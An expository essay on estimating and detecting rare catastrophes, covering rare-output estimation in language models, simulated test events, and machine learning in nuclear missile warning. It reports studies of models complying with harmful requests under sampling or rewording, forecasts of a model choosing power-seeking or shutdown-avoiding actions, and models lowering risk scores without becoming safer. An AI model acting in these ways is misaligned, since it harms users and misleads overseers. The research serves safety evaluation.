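Suppose an event normally occurs once in a million cases, and every form of it is 100,000 times more likely under q, so it occurs once in ten. A thousand draws from q then contain about 100 events, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate is about one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws to find as many events.

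The method fails if q covers one form of the event poorly. If the event can happen in two ways, and q amplifies only the one that accounts for 1% of the event's probability, a thousand draws will almost certainly miss the other. The estimate will then be about 100 times too low, with no sign of the error in the sample.

Someone must also judge whether the event occurred, and the judge's false alarms create the same base rate problem. If the true rate is one in a million but the judge wrongly flags one harmless case in 10,000, the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high, even if the estimate is otherwise perfect.

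Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the method on three small language models. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of one. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice when the input was random, such as a string of English words or hexadecimal characters. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true values, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

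They compared importance sampling with "activation extrapolation", which uses the model's internal activity and does not require finding an input that causes the event. Their main version split the activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, but it assumes the parts are independent. Both importance sampling methods did better than this version, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant.

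But importance sampling depends on finding examples. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes that output's probability easy to estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an unadjusted estimate of zero, which is dangerous because it looks like evidence of safety. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, but they fitted the adjustment using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

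Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, estimates the event's probability in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the samples closest to the event and generates new ones from them. It was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate.

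Later work has moved from single tokens to whole answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 1% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 27% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. The researchers also estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling takes. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results.

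They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore not hold for another. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

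In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while staying as close as possible to the original. They tested more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with retraining included.

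The individual estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller of two models, typically 95% of the estimates for these very rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the weights of the examples they find whether the method has missed other ways the event could happen.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, without a proposal distribution. It repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the event. This removes the need to train a second model, but the method still needs a good signal of which partial answers are promising.

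### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It can help when each case has a score for how close it came to failure, even if none failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict, from a small test, the worst result among a much larger number of queries. The score was based on how often a query would produce a specified bad behaviour if asked repeatedly.

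1. Measure this probability, p, for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries would exceed each one.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to the share that matches the planned use, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose that, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold drop in the share of queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Two more tenfold drops, to one query in 100,000, bring it to 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

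Engineers could apply the same method to a detector's scores on harmless cases, to forecast how often one will cross the threshold.

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

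They also asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different instructions. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

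These experiments assumed that queries in later use would come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Most of their tests on dangerous substances also measured the probability of one particular answer, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

The forecast can fail even if the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the forecast's error to several causes. The few highest scores vary by chance from one test to another. The true relationship may be a curve rather than a straight line. The test may not include a rare kind of query that will appear in later use. If one query in 100 million is dangerous in a way that others are not, a test of a million will probably contain none, while 10 billion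 queries in use will include about 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low, possibly because they had generated all their queries about a given substance from a single instruction. Real prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss the worst kind.

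More complicated curves may not help much. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined toxicity scores from four language models and found that estimates of how quickly extreme scores became rarer added no useful information beyond simpler statistics.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful content later in its answer. They therefore recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

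## Stand-ins for real catastrophes in training and testing

Engineers cannot measure a detector's sensitivity directly without real events, so they use simulated, staged, smaller or near-miss events as stand-in positives. How much a good result proves depends on how the stand-in differs from a real catastrophe.

| Stand-in | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller event of the same kind | A moderate earthquake | Whether everything from sensor to alarm works on a real event | Whether larger events look the same |
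| Near miss | Four Soviet missiles fired for training in March 1980 | Whether sensors detect the early stages | What the later stages would look like |
| Physical simulation | A computed storm unlike any on record | How the detector responds to events nobody has observed | Whether the simulated physics and noise are right |
| Artificial example made from real ones | A case halfway between two recorded events | Whether extra positives improve training | Anything outside the range of the recorded events |
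| Staged event in live operation | The image of a gun on a passenger's bag | How people and machines respond during normal work | Whether real events would be as easy to spot |

### Hazards with many smaller siblings

Seismologists have millions of records of earthquakes below magnitude 4 but a limited number of usable records of larger ones, according to *Deep learning for magnitude prediction in earthquake early warning* (2019). Yet a warning system must also work for earthquakes larger than any its region has had before, as *The transformer earthquake alerting model* (2020) points out.

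Large earthquakes can produce signals with different shapes from those of small ones, because a large earthquake breaks a long stretch of fault while a small one starts from practically a point. Strong shaking can also exceed a seismometer's range, which cuts off the peaks of the recording. In *Real-time Earthquake Early Warning with Deep Learning* (2020), magnitude estimates were as good for large earthquakes as for small ones, except for two, including the magnitude 6.0 main shock, whose recordings had lost their peaks.

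In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about extreme storms from weaker ones. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure, so for one version they removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They then tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

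The version trained on all the data forecast the storms' growth fairly well. The version trained without strong storms barely went below 980, and when a forecast began with a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its forecasts of ordinary weather and weak storms were as good as the other versions', so a test on those would not have revealed the problem. Sun and his co-authors also removed a quarter of the data at random while keeping the strong storms, and this did no harm, which shows that the failure came from the missing storms rather than the smaller amount of data.

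The model did better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean. It could then forecast many Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) later described a real case of this. In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell over the Dubai area in 12 hours, while the highest such figure for Dubai in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Their training data included similar storms with as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

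This distinction may explain part of a dispute about AI weather forecasts. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* makes the claim in its title, but Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the opposite for record-breaking heat in every region they considered. They argue that earlier studies compared single forecasts that aimed at different quantities, instead of comparing probabilities. But a local heat record may be well within what other regions have experienced. The strongest winds are a harder test. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that an AI model called FGN predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the leading physics-based system, but tended to underestimate their peak winds.

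Storm forecasters can keep learning from new storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones. On average, its forecasts are as good as those that leading models make a day later. Nobody can build such a database for nuclear missile attacks. Engineers can test satellites and radars on real missiles during test launches, usually a few at a time. But they can only simulate a mass attack, which would bring hundreds of missiles at once and might destroy some of the sensors.

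### Artificial examples made from real ones

When a detector has few positives to learn from, engineers often manufacture more. The best-known method is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE creates an artificial positive in four steps:

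1. Take a real positive, xᵢ, described by a list of numbers.
2. Find the five real positives most similar to it and pick one at random, xⱼ.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Create the new case xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), which lies on the straight line between the two.

Suppose one earthquake's shaking peaked at 4 units and lasted 10 seconds, and a similar one's peaked at 6 units and lasted 20 seconds. If λ is 0.3, the artificial earthquake's shaking peaks at 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6 units and lasts 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 seconds.

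SMOTE creates each artificial case between two real ones, so it can fill gaps among recorded events but can't produce one with a higher peak than the strongest on record. An artificial case may also be physically impossible, because the formula doesn't represent how earthquakes work.

Artificial cases also add no independent evidence to a test. If a detector catches 20 out of 20 real events, its sensitivity is above 86% with 95% confidence. If engineers turn those 20 events into 1,000 artificial ones and the detector catches them all, the same formula gives a lower bound of 99.7%, but the evidence still comes from 20 events.

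Engineers often make the results look better still by mistakenly running SMOTE before they set aside their test cases. Some of the artificial training cases are then blends of the test cases, so the model is no longer tested on new data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications contain this mistake. They cite a 2021 review of more than 20 studies that had predicted premature birth with near-perfect scores. Those scores fell sharply when the reviewers set aside the test cases first.

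A newer alternative is to use generative models, which learn the overall pattern of the positives and draw new cases from it. They can produce more varied cases than SMOTE, but a model trained on 20 events still has only those 20 to learn from. Intharah and colleagues also cite a comparison of ten rebalancing methods, including generative ones, in which not rebalancing was competitive on most of the 13 datasets.

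Physical simulation can produce events that are missing from the historical record because it adds knowledge of how events work. Climate scientists call an extreme event a "gray swan" if nobody has observed it but people could foresee it by combining physical knowledge with historical data, as *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* explains. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made such storms out of ordinary hurricanes. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a computer to search for small changes to the initial weather that would send it into the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm followed a path similar to Sandy's, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes. These storms are only as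 believable as the weather model that produced them, which has to be right about conditions nobody has observed.

### Does rebalancing help?

Engineers use SMOTE to rebalance training data because they expect a detector to neglect the rare class otherwise. Most of the evidence for it comes from researchers promoting their own methods. Intharah and colleagues examined 69 papers that proposed a new method for imbalanced data, and 68 of them reported that their own method was the best overall.

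Independent studies have been less favourable. In a large comparison from 2019, SMOTE did raise the average AUROC of one kind of model from 0.857 to 0.900, but the study did not test strong modern models or compare SMOTE with moving the threshold. Elor and Averbuch-Elor made the comparison with strong models in 2022 and found that rebalancing helped weak models but did not improve the predictions of strong ones.

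Rebalancing also spoils calibration. Intharah and colleagues list several medical studies with this result:

- Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that SMOTE and simpler rebalancing methods made logistic regression greatly overestimate risks without increasing AUROC.
- Yang and colleagues (2024) built 1,566 prediction models from health records. Duplicating positives or discarding negatives generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks.
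- Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to machine learning models in simulations. Models without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated, and later adjustment could not always repair the others.
- Andersen and colleagues (2026) found no systematic gain in ranking and consistently worse calibration across ten datasets with more than 600,000 patients.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* is more favourable to SMOTE. In models built from many decision trees, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error by only 0.009, and better ranking typically made up for this increase. Randomly discarding negatives raised the error much more, from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive.

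Intharah and colleagues' own experiments suggest why SMOTE so often appears to work. They compared it with no rebalancing on many combinations of datasets and models. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of comparisons on G-mean (the square root of the product of sensitivity and one minus the false positive rate), but in only 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on AUPRC. Of these measures, only G-mean depends on the alarm threshold. SMOTE had mostly made the models more likely to raise an alarm, which an engineer can achieve by lowering the threshold. With two strong kinds of model, tuning the threshold without SMOTE gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

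For a detector of rare catastrophes, it is usually better to train on the original data, check the calibration and then set the threshold according to the consequences of false alarms and misses. These studies covered data in tables, so they are weaker evidence about images, sound or text.

### The argument from simulated to real events

Engineers who rely on simulations usually make an argument like this:

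1. The detector catches most simulated events and raises few false alarms on simulated harmless cases.
2. The simulated events contain the features that the detector uses, in the form they would have in a real event.
3. The simulated background is realistic.
4. The simulation covers the relevant ways the event can happen.
5. The detector will therefore catch most real events and raise few false alarms.

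A test establishes only the first premise. Each of the others has failed in practice.

The second failed, at least partly, for software that looks for weapons in X-rays of baggage. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019) made training images by pasting X-rays of 123 guns, gun parts and knives into X-rays of harmless bags. They compared a detector trained on these composites with one trained on real X-rays of bags containing such items. The table gives mean average precision, which is similar to AUPRC averaged over the three kinds of item.

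| Training images | Score on genuine images | Score on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Composites | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half of each | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The first two detectors look equally good on composites, but one does worse on genuine images, especially at finding knives, where it scored 0.66 and the other scored 0.85. The pasting may not be the only cause of this difference, because the composites also contained a smaller variety of weapons.

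The third premise failed in DARPA's 1999 test of intrusion detectors, which was part of the programme whose harmless traffic Axelsson had distrusted. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed how unrealistic that traffic was by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each message that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training traffic. With a byte from the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was about as good as the best systems in the original contest.

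The trick worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, whereas traffic to a real university server came from 24,924. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, the same detector caught no attacks. Another of their detectors had caught many attacks because a counter in the hostile messages was lower by one than in the harmless ones. They believed the counter differed because the simulation's designers had generated the attacks on a different machine.

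Real background data can also contain combinations of failures that a simulation would be unlikely to include. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People around San Francisco, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on, according to a Reuters story in Aletihad. A geophysicist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the system, said he knew of no earlier false alert like it. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress told the agency that the alert had confused emergency managers and the public.

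USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. Five seismometers had sent readings that the system classified as an earthquake. A communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres made three of the readings false. A fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

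This was partly a common-cause failure, since one fault misled three stations. Suppose each station gives a false reading in one minute out of 10,000. A simulation that treated the five stations as independent would produce false readings at all of them together once in 10²⁰ minutes. If three of them always failed together, this would happen once in 10¹² minutes, a hundred million times as often. That is still only once in about 2 million years, so false readings at the other two stations must also have been far more common than in this example. USGS noted that city stations often trigger on local noise, though rarely so strongly.

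The fourth premise failed in Indonesia in 2018. Earthquakes cause about 80% of tsunamis, according to *Volcano generated tsunami recorded in the near source*. On 22 December, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau collapsed into the sea, and waves about 3 metres high struck the coasts of the Sunda Strait 35 to 60 minutes later. The warning system missed this tsunami and another that year in Palu Bay, and together they killed more than 2,000 people. A detector that caught 99% of earthquake tsunamis and none of the others would catch only about 79% of all tsunamis, and tests using only simulated earthquakes would not reveal the gap, however many were run.

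People could have known about this mechanism. *Modelling of the tsunami from the December 22, 2018 lateral collapse* describes a tsunami about 2 metres high in 1981, probably caused by a small landslide on the same side of the volcano. One such event is reason enough to include volcanic collapse in simulations, though it provides far too little data to train a detector or measure its sensitivity.

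### Tests of whether success will transfer

Engineers can check the premises before a real event occurs. They can test whether a detector can handle a mechanism that nobody thought of by leaving one known mechanism out of the training data, testing the detector on it, and repeating this for each mechanism in turn. For example, they could train a tsunami detector only on tsunamis caused by earthquakes and then test it on tsunamis caused by landslides.

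When engineers test a model by leaving events out of its training data, the result depends on how much they leave out. Sun and colleagues' weather model did fairly well when trained without strong storms from one ocean, but failed when trained without strong storms from any ocean. If they had run only the first test, they might have concluded that the model could handle storms of unprecedented strength. Engineers should therefore leave out whole families of related events, not just one variant. Even then, the test covers only mechanisms that somebody has already identified.

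Another check is to train the detector on one simulator and test it on another that a different team built. A large drop in performance suggests that the detector has learned the first simulator's quirks. Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier for hijacked AI agents failed a similar test on a second collection of sessions. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because two simulators can share a mistake, just as Knight and Leveson's students independently made the same errors.

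Engineers can also look for a simulator's artifacts directly:

- Build a detector that should not work, as Mahoney and Chan did, such as one that sees only the length of a file or a single byte. If it performs well, the test is faulty.
- Replace the simulated background with real background and see which detections disappear.
- Insert something harmless by the same method as the dangerous events. A baggage detector that has learned to recognise weapons should ignore a hairbrush pasted into a bag, but one that has learned to recognise pasting will flag it.
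- Ask what each detection was based on. Mahoney and Chan became suspicious when detectors flagged attacks on public web servers because the sender's address was new, since public servers get new visitors all the time.

### Threat images in airport X-rays

Staging events during live operation avoids the problem of an unrealistic background. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately tells them whether the threat was a projection. The projections measure screeners' performance and also make threat images more common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

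Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked these results against a more realistic test. They had records of 1,199,838 projections, shown on 2.9% of bags to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through screening in their luggage.

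Screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of projections to find 90% of real threats. If that screener found only 79% of real threats, they would miss about twice as many as expected from the projections.

The projections were still useful for comparing screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But even a moderately reliable score required about 100 projections per screener, and more as the average score rose. The average score may have risen because screening improved or because screeners came to recognise the stored images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a survey in which screeners judged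 that 24% of projected images contained visible artifacts.

### A fake gravitational wave

In 2010 the LIGO and Virgo observatories had never detected a gravitational wave, so nobody knew whether their scientists would recognise one. A small group secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal of two dense objects spiralling into each other. The analysts knew that a "blind injection" like this might happen, but they did not know whether or when one had.

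Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how the analysts found the signal in data from 16 September 2010. They had to work out how often noise alone would produce something as convincing, and they did so without simulating the noise:

1. They shifted the data from one LIGO site by a multiple of five seconds relative to the other. A real wave takes much less time to travel between the sites, so any match in the shifted data had to be a coincidence.
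2. They repeated this with every possible shift over four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise.
3. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years.
4. Their search could have found a candidate in six different categories, so they multiplied the rate by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

Shifting the data gives a huge amount of realistic background, but it cannot reveal common-cause failures. If an electrical storm disturbed both sites at once, its traces in the two data streams would no longer line up after the shift. The analysts therefore also checked seismometers, magnetometers and radio receivers at the sites, and found nothing that could explain the signal. They concluded that it was probably a gravitational wave before the organisers revealed that it was fake.

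One success in one trial shows only that the search would catch more than 5% of such signals, so the exercise was more valuable as a test of procedures than as a measurement of sensitivity. In an earlier run, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the analysts' rules had rejected an injected signal because of ground vibrations at one of the sites. A rule that discards noisy data can also discard a real event, and people may not notice until someone inserts a known event.

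This is also a case where stand-ins worked. The upgraded LIGO detectors recorded their first real gravitational wave in September 2015, and it had the shape that theory predicted. Physicists could simulate realistic signals because they could calculate them from a well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an enemy would attack.

### Staged attacks on a missile warning system

Hidden tests are more dangerous in missile warning because people may act on them, as they acted on simulated data that accidentally reached live displays in November 1979. Announcing a test makes this less likely, but an announced test can't show how officers respond to an alarm they think is real.

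Frequent hidden tests would also make an alarm weaker evidence of a real attack. If testers staged one convincing attack a year and a real attack came once in 1,000 years, officers who saw a convincing attack would be right to put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that it was a test. They might then respond too slowly to a real one. Projected bombs also far outnumber real ones at airports, but the screening system reveals a projection as soon as the screener reacts, so the screener can search the bag if the threat is not a projection. Even there, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports no projection. A missile warning centre could also reveal each test as soon as officers react, but any delay or fault in doing so could lead to a response to an imaginary attack.

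### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector needs no positive examples, real or artificial. Engineers train it only on normal cases, and it raises an alarm when a new case differs too much from them. It can therefore catch kinds of events that nobody has simulated.

Mahoney and Chan's more serious detectors gave an unfamiliar value the score

t × n / r

where n is the number of training cases, r is the number of different values among them, and t is the time since the last new value. Suppose that the training cases are A, A, B, B, B and the next one is C. Then n is 5, r is 2, and t is 3 because the first B arrived three cases earlier, so C scores 7.5. A new value is more surprising if the data has been monotonous for a long time.

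An unusual event may be harmless, and there are so many kinds of rare harmless events that one happens nearly all the time. Of the 24,924 addresses that contacted the university server, 45% appeared in only one session. More than half first appeared in the second half of the data, so new addresses would still have been common after a longer training period.

If engineers set an anomaly detector to flag the most unusual 0.1% of cases, its false positive rate will be about 0.1%, however well it models normal behaviour. That rate is far too high for a one-in-a-million event. A dangerous event also may not look unusual, especially if an attacker is trying to blend in.

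Sometimes measurements are unusual only in combination. Before the Dubai storm, neither the wind from the south nor the humidity was unprecedented, but together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the training data. But checking combinations causes many more false alarms. Twenty measurements form 190 pairs, and if the check on each pair independently flags 0.1% of harmless cases, the detector flags about 17% of them overall.

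Anak Krakatau shows how hard it is to interpret unusual readings in advance. *Complex hazard cascade culminating in the Anak Krakatau sector collapse* reports that instruments measured unusual heat, gas emissions, earthquakes, low-frequency sound and movement of the volcano's side before the collapse. None of these was a sufficient warning on its own at the time, though they look like warnings in hindsight. To know which readings justify an evacuation, volcanologists would need records of other volcanoes with similar readings, including those that did not collapse.

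An anomaly detector is therefore better suited to prompting a closer look than to triggering a costly response. It can also monitor another detector's inputs. When Sun and colleagues' weather model met storms stronger than any in its training data, its forecasts were badly wrong, with nothing in them to indicate the error. A simple check for pressure below the training range could have warned forecasters not to rely on them.

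## Machine learning in nuclear missile warning

Before a missile warning reaches the President, a machine learning model could classify what one sensor has detected, combine data from several sensors, or help write the assessment that commanders read. Each of these uses could change how often officers face a false alarm and how likely they are to miss a real attack, even though none gives a computer control over weapons.

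### What exists and what people have proposed

Governments keep most details of their warning systems secret. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

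Other uses are still proposals. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) quotes a US commission on AI that wanted models to check detections by single sensors and "potentially eliminate false detections". Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones and to monitor sensor readings for signs of a malfunction.

| Task | Who or what does it now | Most advanced machine-learning step described |
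|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor data | Software tracks objects and people interpret them | Northrop Grumman's software, in development in 2024 |
| Combining sensors | People compare satellite and radar reports | Plans by the Defense Innovation Unit |
| Finding faulty sensors | People and conventional programs | Proposal |
| Presenting assessments | Officers report to commanders | Proposal |

*AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), an article by the campaign group ICAN reposted on nuclear-news, states that armed forces already use AI to identify missile launches. That may be true, but the description would also fit the older semi-automated software.

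### Commitments on launch decisions

In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers often describe AI as a tool to help human decision-makers, according to War on the Rocks. ICAN found no government or strategist who currently wants AI to take charge of launch decisions.

Public debate still centres on the possibility of AI launching missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this fixation has led people to neglect more realistic threats. It discusses a widely reported King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

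A promise that a human will decide whether to launch does not limit AI's role in producing the warning on which that human acts. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, expects the most serious risks to come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". A President could keep sole authority to launch and still rely entirely on a model's warning that an attack was under way.

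### Better use of data and time

Supporters of machine learning point out that satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can examine in a crisis. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a model can find patterns faster and analyse the data more comprehensively than a person. This could give leaders more time to decide.

In the model of mistaken launches by Barrett and colleagues, officers with 3.25 minutes to decide fail to resolve about 40% of alarms in time. Cutting the average time needed to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2 would lower this to about 20%. But Tamburrini argues that people must carefully verify a machine-learning model's answer because a mistake could be catastrophic. If verification added 1.5 minutes to the average, the benefit would disappear.

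A model could also notice things that tired people miss, such as a sensor that has started to give odd readings. But machine learning isn't always necessary. After the false alarms of 1980, NORAD used conventional programs to check that outgoing messages matched their inputs, and engineers can test such programs much more thoroughly than machine learning models.

Northrop Grumman may have chosen the best use of machine learning in missile warning. Sunlit clouds, satellites and falling debris appear all the time, so developers can collect many recordings of these harmless objects and measure how often a model mistakes them for missiles.

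### No real attack to learn from

Tamburrini and Messmer both argue that models need large amounts of training data, while nuclear launches and crises have produced very little. The best reply is that a classifier has to recognise missiles, not attacks. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, and engineers understand how rocket motors burn. If a classifier recognised all of 300 varied launches that were not in its training data, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its sensitivity to similar launches is above 99%.

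This reply works for single missiles but not for a mass attack, which engineers can only simulate. It also doesn't help a model judge intent. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context, so even a perfect classifier that identified the four Soviet training missiles of March 1980 as missiles could not have determined from that alone whether they were a threat.

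### Unfamiliar conditions in a crisis

Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles. Suppose a model has 99% sensitivity and a false positive rate of one in a million in peacetime, but one in 1,000 during a crisis, when forces move in unusual ways. Suppose the crisis also raises the prior probability of an attack to one in 1,000. After an alarm, officers who trusted the peacetime false positive rate would calculate a 99.9% probability of an attack, when the correct figure would be about 50%.

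Human officers have the same problem, since they have trained mostly in peacetime and never seen an attack. Engineers can program a model to flag inputs outside the range of its training data. These flags are useful if officers then check other evidence, but a crisis may produce so many unusual readings that officers see flags constantly.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy could try to make a model miss an attack, and a third party could try to make it report an attack that isn't happening. Tamburrini cites experiments in which neural networks misclassified school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles after researchers altered the images in ways people would hardly notice.

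Fooling a missile warning system would be harder, because the attacker would have to change a rocket's heat or radar reflection instead of a digital picture, and could not practise on the secret model. A second type of sensor would make the task harder still. These obstacles apply to satellite and radar data, but an attacker could more easily get false information into a model that also uses other intelligence. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media faster than intelligence services could check it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

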